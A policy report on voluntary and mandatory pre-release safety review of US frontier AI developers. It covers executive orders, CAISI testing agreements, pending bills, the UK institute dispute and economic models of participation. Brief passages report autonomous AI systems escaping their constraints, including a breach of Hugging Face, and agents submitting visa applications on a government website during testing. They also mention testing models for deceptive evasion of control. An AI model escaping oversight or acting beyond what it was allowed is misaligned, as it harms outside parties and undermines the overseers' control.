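# Voluntary and Mandatory Safety Review of Frontier AI Developers

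## What makes a safety review voluntary or mandatory

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. The best-known American examples are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. In a safety review, someone outside the team that built such a model examines it, or the developer's safeguards, for serious risks. A review is voluntary if the government asks developers to take part but lets them decline, and mandatory if the law requires them to take part and penalizes those that don't. The US federal government has mostly relied on voluntary review, and by late 2026 whether it should continue to do so was one of the main disputes about AI in Congress.

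Policies define the frontier differently. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover companies whose models take more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train, but only if they also have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research. Anthropic concedes that dangerous models may become cheaper to train, in which case a threshold based on capability might make more sense. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 already uses a capability threshold. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the Director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decide which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified benchmark of their ability to carry out cyber operations.

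### What a reviewer looks for

Pre-release tests concentrate on a few ways in which a model could contribute to very large harm. President Biden's earlier Executive Order 14110, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave three examples: models that make it substantially easier for non-experts to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, models that automatically find and exploit software weaknesses across many targets, and models that evade human control through deception. Most later schemes use variations of this list. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests frontier models by agreement with their developers, focuses on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic's list covers biological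 weapons, cyber operations, loss of control, and automated research and development, which it includes because AI systems doing research could speed up the other dangers. Executive Order 14409 is much narrower, with a benchmark that measures only cyber capability.

Much of the work is red-teaming, in which testers act as adversaries and try to draw harmful outputs or unexpected behaviour out of the model. They need more access than a customer has, because a model that refuses to write attack code may still be able to write it, and someone may find a way round the refusal. Executive Order 14110 therefore covered a model with dangerous abilities even if its developer released it with safeguards. For the same reason, the agreements with CAISI let officials test models with some safeguards reduced or removed, which Tech Newsday's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to share AI models with U.S. government*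 (2026) reports. A full test measures what the model can do without safeguards, and then how well the safeguards hold.

Testers examine one system at one moment, usually just before release, while auditors examine whether the company follows its published safety procedures, how its internal controls work, and how it protects its model weights (the trained numerical parameters that in effect make up the model). A developer could do well on the test and badly on the audit. As Anthropic points out, a model that is safe to deploy is not safe if somebody can steal it, and testing the model cannot show how well the company guards it.

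OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal law, separates model testing from company audits. CAISI would test the most capable models before public release, and an independent third party would audit each large developer once a year for compliance with its safety obligations. OpenAI also wants periodic technical assessments between releases, since testing only at release may leave officials knowing too little about how capabilities are developing, including in models that a company runs internally. The outside evaluator Anthropic proposes would do some of both jobs. It would have access to the developer's most capable models and an unredacted copy of the developer's latest risk report, and would publish its own view of whether the report's claims hold up.

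### The four parts of "voluntary"

Whether a safety review is voluntary depends on at least four separate matters: whether a developer must enter the scheme, what it must hand over, whether the reviewer can delay or block a release, and what happens if the developer refuses. A scheme can be lenient on one of these and strict on another, though people tend to describe the whole scheme as either voluntary or not.

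The plainest difference is whether a developer must take part. Developers can legally stay out of the framework under Executive Order 14409, and section 3(c) bars reading the order as authority for a compulsory licence or permit. The American AI Security Act, a House bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would make participation mandatory. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers of covered models would have to give the NSA access before first release and again before deploying a substantially modified version.

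What the developer hands over can range from a published document to the model itself. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill calls for access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, according to Tam's *United States*. This compulsory arrangement is less extensive than the voluntary one with CAISI, because it does not require developers to give government testers a version of the model with its safeguards removed, as companies that have signed CAISI agreements may be doing.

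The word "mandatory" misleads most often about who controls release. OpenAI proposes a compulsory test but would give CAISI no power to approve or block the model. The developer would publish the findings, explain how it had responded, and decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release without penalty. The Gottheimer–Lawler bill would give the NSA more control, since release would generally depend on the developer carrying out the agency's recommendations. The NSA would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and the developer could again go ahead if the government failed to finish in time. Representative Jay Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would instead let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model on finding that it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation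 In The New Congress* (2026).

A developer that refuses a safety review faces a legal penalty under a mandatory rule but not, at least formally, under a voluntary scheme. But a government can pressure developers to take part without legally requiring it. OpenAI suggests, for instance, that federal agencies should stop using frontier systems that have not gone through a recognised safety evaluation, so a developer that skipped the review would lose government customers. A government's use of powers outside the scheme may also affect whether developers comply. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities, and suggests that Congress may want to weigh how such actions affect companies' compliance with the voluntary order.

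The table compares four common arrangements on these parts. Its example of a licence is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that developers would need a new federal department's authorisation to develop qualifying advanced models and its approval before deploying them.

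| Arrangement | Must the developer enter? | What does it hand over? | Can the reviewer delay or block release? | What follows a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test by agreement (CAISI's agreements; Executive Order 14409) | No | Access to the model before release, on agreed terms | No; under the order the developer offers a window of up to 30 days | No legal penalty; possibly other costs |
| Duty to publish (California's law) | Yes, above a size threshold | A public safety framework and incident reports | No; the duty involves no review before release | A legal penalty |
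| Duty to submit (American AI Security Act) | Yes, for covered models | The model, with information on training, tests and deployment plans | Yes, within a time limit | A breach of the law |
| Licence (Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act) | Yes, before development | Whatever the department needs to inspect and approve the model | Yes; release requires approval | No lawful development or release; up to 20 years in prison for some reckless violations |

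Executive Order 14110 does not fit neatly into any of these rows. Its section 4.2 relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry for national defence. It told the Secretary of Commerce to require regular reports from any company developing, or showing an intent to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", roughly a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that performs well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Companies were to report their training plans, who owned and held the model weights, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-team tests. Until the Commerce Department set the technical conditions, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the figure Anthropic later proposed. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold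 was 10²³. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

So companies had to take part, and they had to share a good deal of information. But section 4.2 gave officials no right to run their own tests on a company's model and no power to hold up a release. It also did not require companies to test for every danger it listed. Until the government had written guidance on red-teaming, companies had to report only the results of tests they had conducted.

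### From the 2023 commitments to the bills in Congress

In 2023 leading developers gave the White House a set of voluntary safety commitments, and on 30 October that year Biden signed Executive Order 14110. OpenAI and Anthropic made their first testing agreements with the Commerce Department in 2024. Trump rescinded Biden's order on 20 January 2025, which removed the basis for its reporting duty, but the testing agreements stayed in place. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated theirs to suit the new administration's priorities. Executive Order 14409 followed on 2 June. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that on 29 September the heads of several large technology companies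 signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside audits, which has no formal enforcement mechanism and which Trump called "morally binding". Members of Congress were meanwhile drafting mandatory rules. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act in June, and the Sanders–Casar bill and a draft from Senate negotiators followed in September. The Senate draft would place a duty of care on AI companies and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The American AI Security Act followed in November. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026), published on 4 December, found no clear consensus on which ideas could become law, with Democrats due to take control of Congress in the new year.

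### Who wants what

The White House wants developers to cooperate with the government without needing its permission. In his June order, Trump refused to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation", and since the September accord he has encouraged what he calls self-policing.

Anthropic wants the law to require developers to test, publish and engage an outside evaluator, and it wants some public authority to block or deter dangerous releases. Its June framework offered policymakers several options for the form of that authority. Under the draft bill it has since shared with members of Congress, only the Commerce Department could act, and only by asking a federal judge to halt the model, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

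OpenAI wants a mandatory federal test, but wants developers to decide whether to release their models. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, its chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called in September for "mandatory, capability-based national AI safety regulation" that would apply only to the few well-funded laboratories at the frontier.

Google wants an industry-based regulator supervised by a federal agency. Its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, discussed the plan on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast (Frazier and Walker, 2026). He would model the regulator on FINRA, the body through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves.

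Companies that favour open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, want federal rules that leave room for such models. OpenAI signed a letter titled *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*. Lehane says its message is that America needs both open and closed models, and adds on OpenAI's behalf that frontier safety rules should not indirectly set policy on open weights.

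Among the lawmakers who propose compulsory review, Gottheimer wants the government "actually looking at these models before they’re deployed". He said at a Washington event in November that private testing organisations lack the capacity and security clearances to do this instead. Sanders wants to go much further, permanently banning superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at most intellectual tasks, and halting some advanced development short of superintelligence until a federal agency exists to oversee the work.

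## How the United States' voluntary review works

Federal officials can examine a frontier model before its release in two ways, both voluntary for the developer. CAISI tests models under agreements with individual companies, the first of which date from 2024. In June 2026, Executive Order 14409 added a second review and gave the leading role to the NSA, the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and helps defend the government's most sensitive networks.

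### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409 gave the Secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the review, and required them to consult the White House and the Commerce Department. The Secretary of War was to act through the NSA, and the Secretary of Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks.

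Their first job was to build the classified cyber benchmark, a set of tests that lets officials compare models. The NSA's Director decides which models are covered after consulting the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cybersecurity policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA, and officials from the Department of War. Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves them free to tell a company very little. Under Section 5, the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a developer cannot use it to challenge a model's designation as covered.

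The secretaries' second job was to design a voluntary framework for developers. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give officials access to it for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and what officials may do with the model. The developer and the government then choose the trusted partners, the organisations that will receive the model early.

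The sequence mainly gives defenders a head start. A model that finds software flaws quickly is as useful to a criminal as to a bank's security team, so it matters who gets it first. Anthropic had already announced in April that selected partners would receive its Mythos model so that they could strengthen their defences before wider release, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Section 2 of the order supports the same effort by directing CISA to help local authorities and companies that run essential services get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. Small banks, utilities and hospitals in rural areas are among those it is meant to help. It also directs the Treasury Secretary to form a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. But section 3 doesn't direct officials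 to judge whether a model is safe to release, and it sets no standard that a model must meet.

Under the order, the government's access to a model can begin 30 days before the developer plans to release it "to other trusted partners", which is often earlier than the public release. Many summaries get this timing wrong. CBS News, for example, describes government access "for up to 30 days before release" and elsewhere refers to release to the public. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks on 1 March and to the public on 1 May. The government's access could begin on 30 January. If the 30 days were counted back from the public release instead, officials might first see the model on 1 April, a month after the banks did.

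The order sets 30 days as a maximum, so a developer that offered the government a week would still be within the framework it describes. The order doesn't specify how long trusted partners should have the model before everyone else, or when the 30 days should run if a developer skips the partner stage and releases directly to the public. The White House's fact sheet on the order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), doesn't mention the number of days.

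Section 3 ends with the clause that rules out using the section to create a compulsory licence. The clause limits only that section, and section 5 leaves agencies' other legal powers intact. The government can still restrict a model on another legal basis, as it did earlier in the year when it blocked foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's latest models. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, calls the order "voluntary in form" while pointing to the classified benchmarks and the review window that the government manages.

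### The draft that Trump rejected

The administration had considered a stricter review. News reports on 4 May said it was weighing a mandatory review before release, prompted by Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. By 21 May, Trump was due to sign a draft order that would have set the review window at 90 days, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a Washington lobbying firm, says he reportedly did so after David Sacks, his former AI czar, raised concerns. Trump said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead", meaning America's lead in AI, as quoted in binarybreakaway's *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026).

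Twelve days later he signed the current order in private. Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* finds it friendlier to industry than the leaked drafts had suggested. Trump and BGR gave reasons for the cancelled signing, but neither specifically explained the cut from 90 days to 30. A shorter review is consistent with the worry about losing a lead, since a 90-day review could hold back a model for much of the time before a competitor's next release. It also gives officials a third of the time to test the model and begin fixing the flaws it finds. BGR acknowledges that some may disagree with the 30 days but calls the voluntary framework "a workable starting point".

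### CAISI's testing agreements

The Commerce Department had been testing models for some time by then. In August 2024 its US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, an announcement from the institute's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), each agreement would give the institute access to major new models before and after public release. The two sides would also jointly research how to evaluate models. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, notes that these memoranda of understanding are not legally binding.

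The Trump administration renamed the institute CAISI in June 2025, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick criticised regulation "used under the guise of national security". CAISI continued its main work of evaluating frontier models, according to Tom's Hardware, and agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 brought the number of participating companies to five. Tom's Hardware concludes that every major American frontier laboratory now participates, but Meta was not among the five.

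NIST's May announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, gives the fullest official description of the work. CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers often give it versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards. The agreements also allow CAISI to study a model after release and to test in classified environments, where it can use secret information about, for example, how a foreign government attacks computer networks.

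Evaluators from other parts of government may join CAISI's tests, and they regularly send it feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group CAISI convenes of national security specialists from different agencies. Their expertise matters most for weapons, because testing whether a model would help someone make a nerve agent requires people who know which steps are difficult, and much of that knowledge is secret.

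The number of evaluations is harder to interpret because NIST doesn't say how many different models they covered, how long CAISI had with each or how many took place before release. Forty evaluations could include several short tests of one model or follow-up work on a model already in use.

According to Tom's Hardware, CAISI also lacks permanent legal standing, and draft bills to give it that standing had not passed. A Commerce Secretary can therefore rename it or change its priorities, as Lutnick has done, and no statute guarantees that its agreements will continue.

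### How the two reviews fit together

The executive order does not mention CAISI. The Commerce Secretary, acting through the Director of NIST, consults on the design of the review, but the Commerce Department is not among those the NSA's Director consults before designating a model. CAISI, the body with the most experience of testing unreleased commercial models, therefore has no formal part in deciding which of them count as covered frontier models.

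In practice, the two reviews probably share people and results. Semafor reported in August that the new framework was expected to resemble the evaluations already under way, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) says that the centre plays a role in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment. CAISI can work in classified environments and with evaluators from other agencies, which would make cooperation easy. NIST also calls CAISI industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing commercial AI systems, and that role would be hard to maintain if developers had to deal with the NSA separately.

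A developer could still go through one review but not the other. A model that gave unusually good advice on growing a dangerous virus but was mediocre at hacking would fall below the NSA's threshold, so government testers would examine it only under a CAISI agreement. If a company without a CAISI agreement submitted a model with strong cyber capabilities to the NSA, the order would not require anyone to check it for biological risks.

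### The framework nobody has published

An official confirmed to CBS News that the administration met its 1 August deadline for the framework, and it invited companies to the White House on 4 August to discuss it. Constantin (2026) reports in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the framework is unclassified but still not public, and that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified. Officials would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start to use it.

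Reports differ on how much the companies knew beforehand. Constantin says OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. Semafor, citing people familiar with the plans, said on the day of the meeting that these companies and Meta had not yet seen details. Both could be right if the companies had seen an early version that later changed, or if different people within them had seen it. According to Semafor, the White House said after the meeting that it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic and didn't plan to release the details.

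Semafor pointed out before the meeting that companies officials had not briefed may have to decide whether to join a scheme whose terms they haven't read. A smaller developer might not know what it would have to hand over, how officials would protect its model, or how to start the process. But the framework may not be aimed at such companies, since people familiar with it told Politico that it would cover only top-tier products from American developers and exempt lower-cost AI software.

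### The case for secrecy

Much of the secrecy is easy to defend. If the government published its benchmark, developers could train their models to do well or badly on those particular tasks, and foreign intelligence services could learn which attacks American officials worry about most. Semafor's commentary on the framework argues that it is mainly useful for giving the government a head start on what is coming, which could help with cyber attack and defence, and that a government would want to keep such an advantage private. The commentator also doubts that there is much to hide, because researchers don't fully understand how large language models work and nobody can yet certify one as safe, much as nobody in the 1920s could have written the rules that later made flying safe.

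AI safety advocates have criticised the secrecy, and the same commentary partly agrees with them. Governments don't use secret methods to approve drugs or test cars. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November, describes how the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crashes cars with dummies inside, shares the data with the public and sets national standards. The NSA's review gives outsiders no similar information, so they can't tell whether its threshold is too high or too low.

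*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists policy paper by Mingyan Liu, focuses on who checks the NSA's work. The NSA's Director has authority to set the standard and decide which models meet it, and nobody outside the process can catch a mistake. Liu would keep the benchmark classified but bring in outside assessors with security clearances from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. These centres already do classified work for the Department of War, and their operating agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. The government would still make the final decision. Liu acknowledges that the extra step would take time and resources, which could be difficult when the window lasts no more than 30 days.

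Liu also complains that the order gives no criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early access to a powerful model is valuable for a company's security and perhaps for its business. A hospital or bank that does not get it has no published standard to use in questioning the decision. Liu wants NIST to write and publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

The case for secrecy seems weakest for the rules on who may apply, how long officials keep a model, what they do with their findings and how they choose partners. The reason for hiding test questions does not apply to these rules. The administration has not classified the framework that presumably contains them. Publishing them would tell an attacker little, and it would let developers know what they were volunteering for.

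### Who tests first

In September a dispute arose over the British government's access to American models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which that government created in 2023, routinely tests advanced models before release and, like CAISI, relies on developers to provide them. Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving the institute access. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, this was the first time Anthropic had left UK AISI out of testing before a release. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model, and that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release.

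Later that month, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A senior American official explained that "they're American companies" and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before foreign partners received the models. A British official confirmed the report to the news agency whose account Bloomberg published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

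It is unclear whether Anthropic made its decision on Mythos 5.1 because of the request. Mint says that Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, but Bloomberg had earlier reported, without giving an explanation, that the institute had not received the model, and the Financial Times had attributed this to a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. UK AISI's early access to Astra doesn't settle the question, since American officials may already have tested that model.

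The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the restriction and that American developers could again give the British institute early access without going against the administration (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026).

UK AISI is the best-funded government body of its kind in the world, according to Bloomberg, and the Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at about an eighth of UK AISI's. UK AISI's funding and expertise helped little when another government asked developers to hold back their models. Developers had no legal duty to share their models with the institute and had been doing so by choice. The institute regained its access through a decision in Washington. A tester that relies on voluntary access needs the consent of the developer and, in practice, of the developer's home government.

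The request would also have made UK AISI wait for its less well-resourced American counterpart. If CAISI or the NSA had a queue, UK AISI would have had less time to test the model before release, or none. American officials could reasonably reply that a model able to break into computer systems is a security risk, and that they should know what it can do before it leaves the country. That supports a short delay, provided the American test is quick.

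### Changes since October

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) describes Clayton as a Wall Street lawyer who has no background in the technology industry and who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The force's other leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*.

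The force advises on policy and doesn't test models. It has 120 days, until about early February 2027, to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Its charter, which the Wall Street Journal obtained and Cybernews summarises, also calls for it to review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to suggest better ways to respond under existing legal powers. The restriction to existing powers suggests that the administration is not, for now, looking to the force for a new law on model testing.

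Clayton has nonetheless spoken of requirements, and the task force is considering whether to make developers report incidents. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) quotes him as saying in an interview, "The American people want to know the government is the cop on the beat." Under a reporting rule, the government would learn about failures after they happened. The rule would not by itself give officials access to a model before release, so a voluntary review could continue unchanged.

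CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), has been moving closer to the White House. On 12 October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to Michael Kratsios, director of the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

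Cairncross is now involved in most of the process. The order requires the NSA's Director to consult him before designating a model, his office asked developers to withhold their models from the British, and he is due to supervise some of CAISI's senior staff. This could make the two reviews work better together. It also puts CAISI's testers under officials whose job includes promoting the president's AI policy, and critics told the Associated Press (AP) that the centre might alter or tone down findings in deference to the industry. The AP article gives no example of this. Others told AP that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

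### Where the process can break down

Developers can't see the threshold that decides whether the order applies to them. It is up to them to ask the government about a particular model, and asking means showing officials a product that is still in development. A company that wrongly believes its model is below the threshold might never ask. The order doesn't require it to ask or give the NSA a way to obtain the model and check.

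The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. CAISI also tests for biological and chemical risks, but Tom's Hardware does not list loss of control among the main risks CAISI examines. Loss of control has been the most visible problem of 2026. AFP describes a series of incidents in which OpenAI's autonomous systems escaped their constraints, beginning with a July breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A high hacking score might have suggested that such a system could do damage if it escaped, but would not have shown whether it was likely to try.

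The order's timetable also depends on a planned release. A model that a company uses only internally has no release date from which to count back 30 days. The developer could still ask the government to assess the model, but the order gives it no particular reason to do so. Yet a model can affect outsiders while its developer is still testing it. Between May and August 2026, Anthropic's agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing, according to a New York Times report cited by MeriTalk.

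CAISI is also short of people and money. The Associated Press describes it as tiny, with a budget of $10 million a year. Its leadership has been unstable. In April the administration pushed out Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, four days after he became director. The Washington Post reported, according to Tom's Hardware, that White House officials were worried about his ties to Anthropic, though he had given up his equity in the company to take the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also served as acting director since then. Some staff have left too. The small budget and turnover would make it hard to recruit specialists even if AI companies weren't competing for them.

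More staff would not solve the problem of how to test AI agents. Sayash Kapoor, an incoming assistant professor at Berkeley who studies how agents are evaluated, told the Associated Press that older tests looked only at the final result. If an agent had to book a flight, the tester checked whether it had booked the right one. The agent might have made a serious mistake along the way, which a tester would find only by reading through every step. Doing this for thousands of long runs takes far more work than checking answers, and there is still no standard procedure for it.

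Officials can't hold up a release under the order or under the CAISI agreements as NIST describes them. A company that receives a worrying result may fix the problem, release the model with a warning or do nothing. NIST says that the agreements help in "driving voluntary product improvements", but its announcement gives no examples of a model that a developer delayed, restricted or altered because of what CAISI found. Officials may well have persuaded companies to make changes in private, since a developer has good reasons to repair a serious flaw before customers or criminals discover it. But the public can't check, and it now has less information than before. By August the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how AI systems performed, and members of Congress had begun to ask why.

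## Why a developer joins or stays out

A developer that can legally refuse a safety review has to decide whether the review is worth it. It may lose time, staff hours and secrets, and officials may use what they find against it. In return it may get early warning of a dangerous flaw, government business, a better reputation, some protection in court and a lower chance of stricter law. A developer that refuses can still benefit from that lower chance, because if other companies' cooperation persuades Congress not to legislate, the refuser avoids the law too. Most economic models of voluntary schemes are attempts to explain how a scheme can survive this free-riding.

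### What the review costs

The review under Executive Order 14409 lasts up to 30 days. A new leading model typically holds first place for roughly seven weeks on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. If the review delays a developer's release by the full 30 days and a rival's next model arrives on schedule, the developer leads for about 19 days instead of 49.

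That is close to the worst case, because not all customers switch when the ranking changes, and the review may add only a few days if officials test the model while the developer finishes its own checks. If the rival's model also goes through a 30-day review, it arrives on 19 May and the first developer has its full 49 days again. A company therefore loses much less from the delay if its competitors accept the same delay, so its decision to join depends partly on what it expects them to do.

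Preparing for a review also takes staff. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, advised developers to set up an internal group to weigh the costs and benefits of joining, and to make sure their confidentiality, security and intellectual-property arrangements could cope with government access. Such a group would have had little information to work with. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the White House had still not published its framework on 10 September. A cautious company would raise its cost estimate to allow for terms it hadn't seen.

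The order calls for protection against leaks and insider threats, but these protections would not stop officials from acting on what they learn. The government has already restricted one developer's models under other legal powers, so a company could reasonably fear that the information it provides will be used to justify another restriction.

The companies that signed the White House accord in September took on a different legal risk. The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise compliance, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out, so signing seemed to have little downside. But the companies made their promises in public, which might allow the Federal Trade Commission to punish a company that breaks them. Companies that did not sign avoid this risk. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts possible enforcement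 by the commission in the accord's favour, but criticises the accord for not making clear when and on what grounds the government may intervene.

The obligations of membership can also grow after a company joins. On 3 December the six corporate signatories agreed with officials to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by the end of the month, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They also committed to minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027.

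### What the developer gets back

Early warning of flaws is probably the benefit that depends least on politics. Government testers have secret knowledge about weapons and foreign attacks that a company cannot get by hiring more engineers, and a developer would rather they find a flaw before a criminal does. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, which suggests that at least one participant wants the tests to continue and improve. OpenAI may also prefer one federal tester to several state ones.

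Reputation is a less certain benefit. *Self-Enforcing Voluntary Agreements and Environmental Reputation* (Cavaliere, 1999) models a monopolist selling products of uncertain environmental quality. The firm may let quality slip if it sells only once, but it may keep quality high over repeated sales to build a good reputation. This works only if customers eventually learn something about the product. The NSA's benchmark is classified and CAISI has stopped publishing its reports, so a company can announce that it took part in a review, but customers can't tell whether it did well or badly.

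Legal protection is also uncertain. Cooley notes that the order creates no new civil liability. But an executive order alone could not shield participants from private lawsuits. A record of outside assessment might help a developer show that it had taken care. The Cato Institute argues that, after an accident, audits would help courts distinguish recklessness from a blind spot in accepted practice. But the same record would hurt a developer that released a model despite a warning.

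Developers may join in the hope of avoiding stricter law. The companies that made commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023 still faced a compulsory reporting order by the end of October, although their cooperation may have influenced what the order required. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the commitments, says officials knew at the time that pledges alone would not be enough (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*).

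### How the threat of a law persuades one firm

Environmental economists have studied this last benefit most closely, because governments have often invited polluters to clean up voluntarily while holding legislation in reserve. Segerson and Miceli (1998), in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, gave the basic condition. A firm accepts an agreement when

V < p × L

where V is what the agreement would cost the firm, L is what the law would cost it, and p is the probability that the law passes if there is no agreement.

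If a law would cost a developer $100 million and has an even chance of passing, the developer should accept any agreement that costs it less than $50 million. If the chance of the law passing falls to one in ten, that limit falls to $10 million, and a government that wants the developer's signature has to ask for less, perhaps a week's access instead of a month's, or a model with its safeguards still in place. The developer may sign in both cases, so the number of signatures is a poor measure of how much testing the government has obtained.

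*Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, an earlier working paper by Segerson and Miceli (1997), found that with a single firm, some agreement always benefits both sides. Agreements can give firms more flexibility than laws do, which lowers the cost of compliance, and the two sides can share the saving. When a law is more likely, pollution generally falls further. If the law is likely enough, the agreement may achieve the reduction that is best for society, but this isn't guaranteed.

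The American review only partly fits this condition. The White House runs the scheme but has said it doesn't want burdensome regulation, so the threat of regulation has to come from Congress and the states. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggested that governments may turn to voluntary agreements because political opposition has made stronger measures infeasible. If so, the existence of a voluntary scheme is a sign that p is low.

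L is also hard to estimate. OpenAI and Anthropic have both asked for mandatory federal rules, though each wants its own version. A federal law might replace a patchwork of state laws or bind a competitor that has been cutting corners, and a company that values those effects enough would be no worse off under the law. The threat of the law would not persuade such a company to join, though it might still join for the early warning.

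### Five developers facing the same law

The condition changes when several firms face the same threat, because each firm's cooperation protects all of them. In an example with invented numbers, five identical developers face a law that has a 0.5 probability of passing and would cost each of them 100. Each developer that joins a voluntary review pays 20 and lowers that probability by 0.08. If k developers join, the expected cost is 20 + 100 × (0.5 − 0.08k), or 70 − 8k, for each member and 50 − 8k for each outsider.

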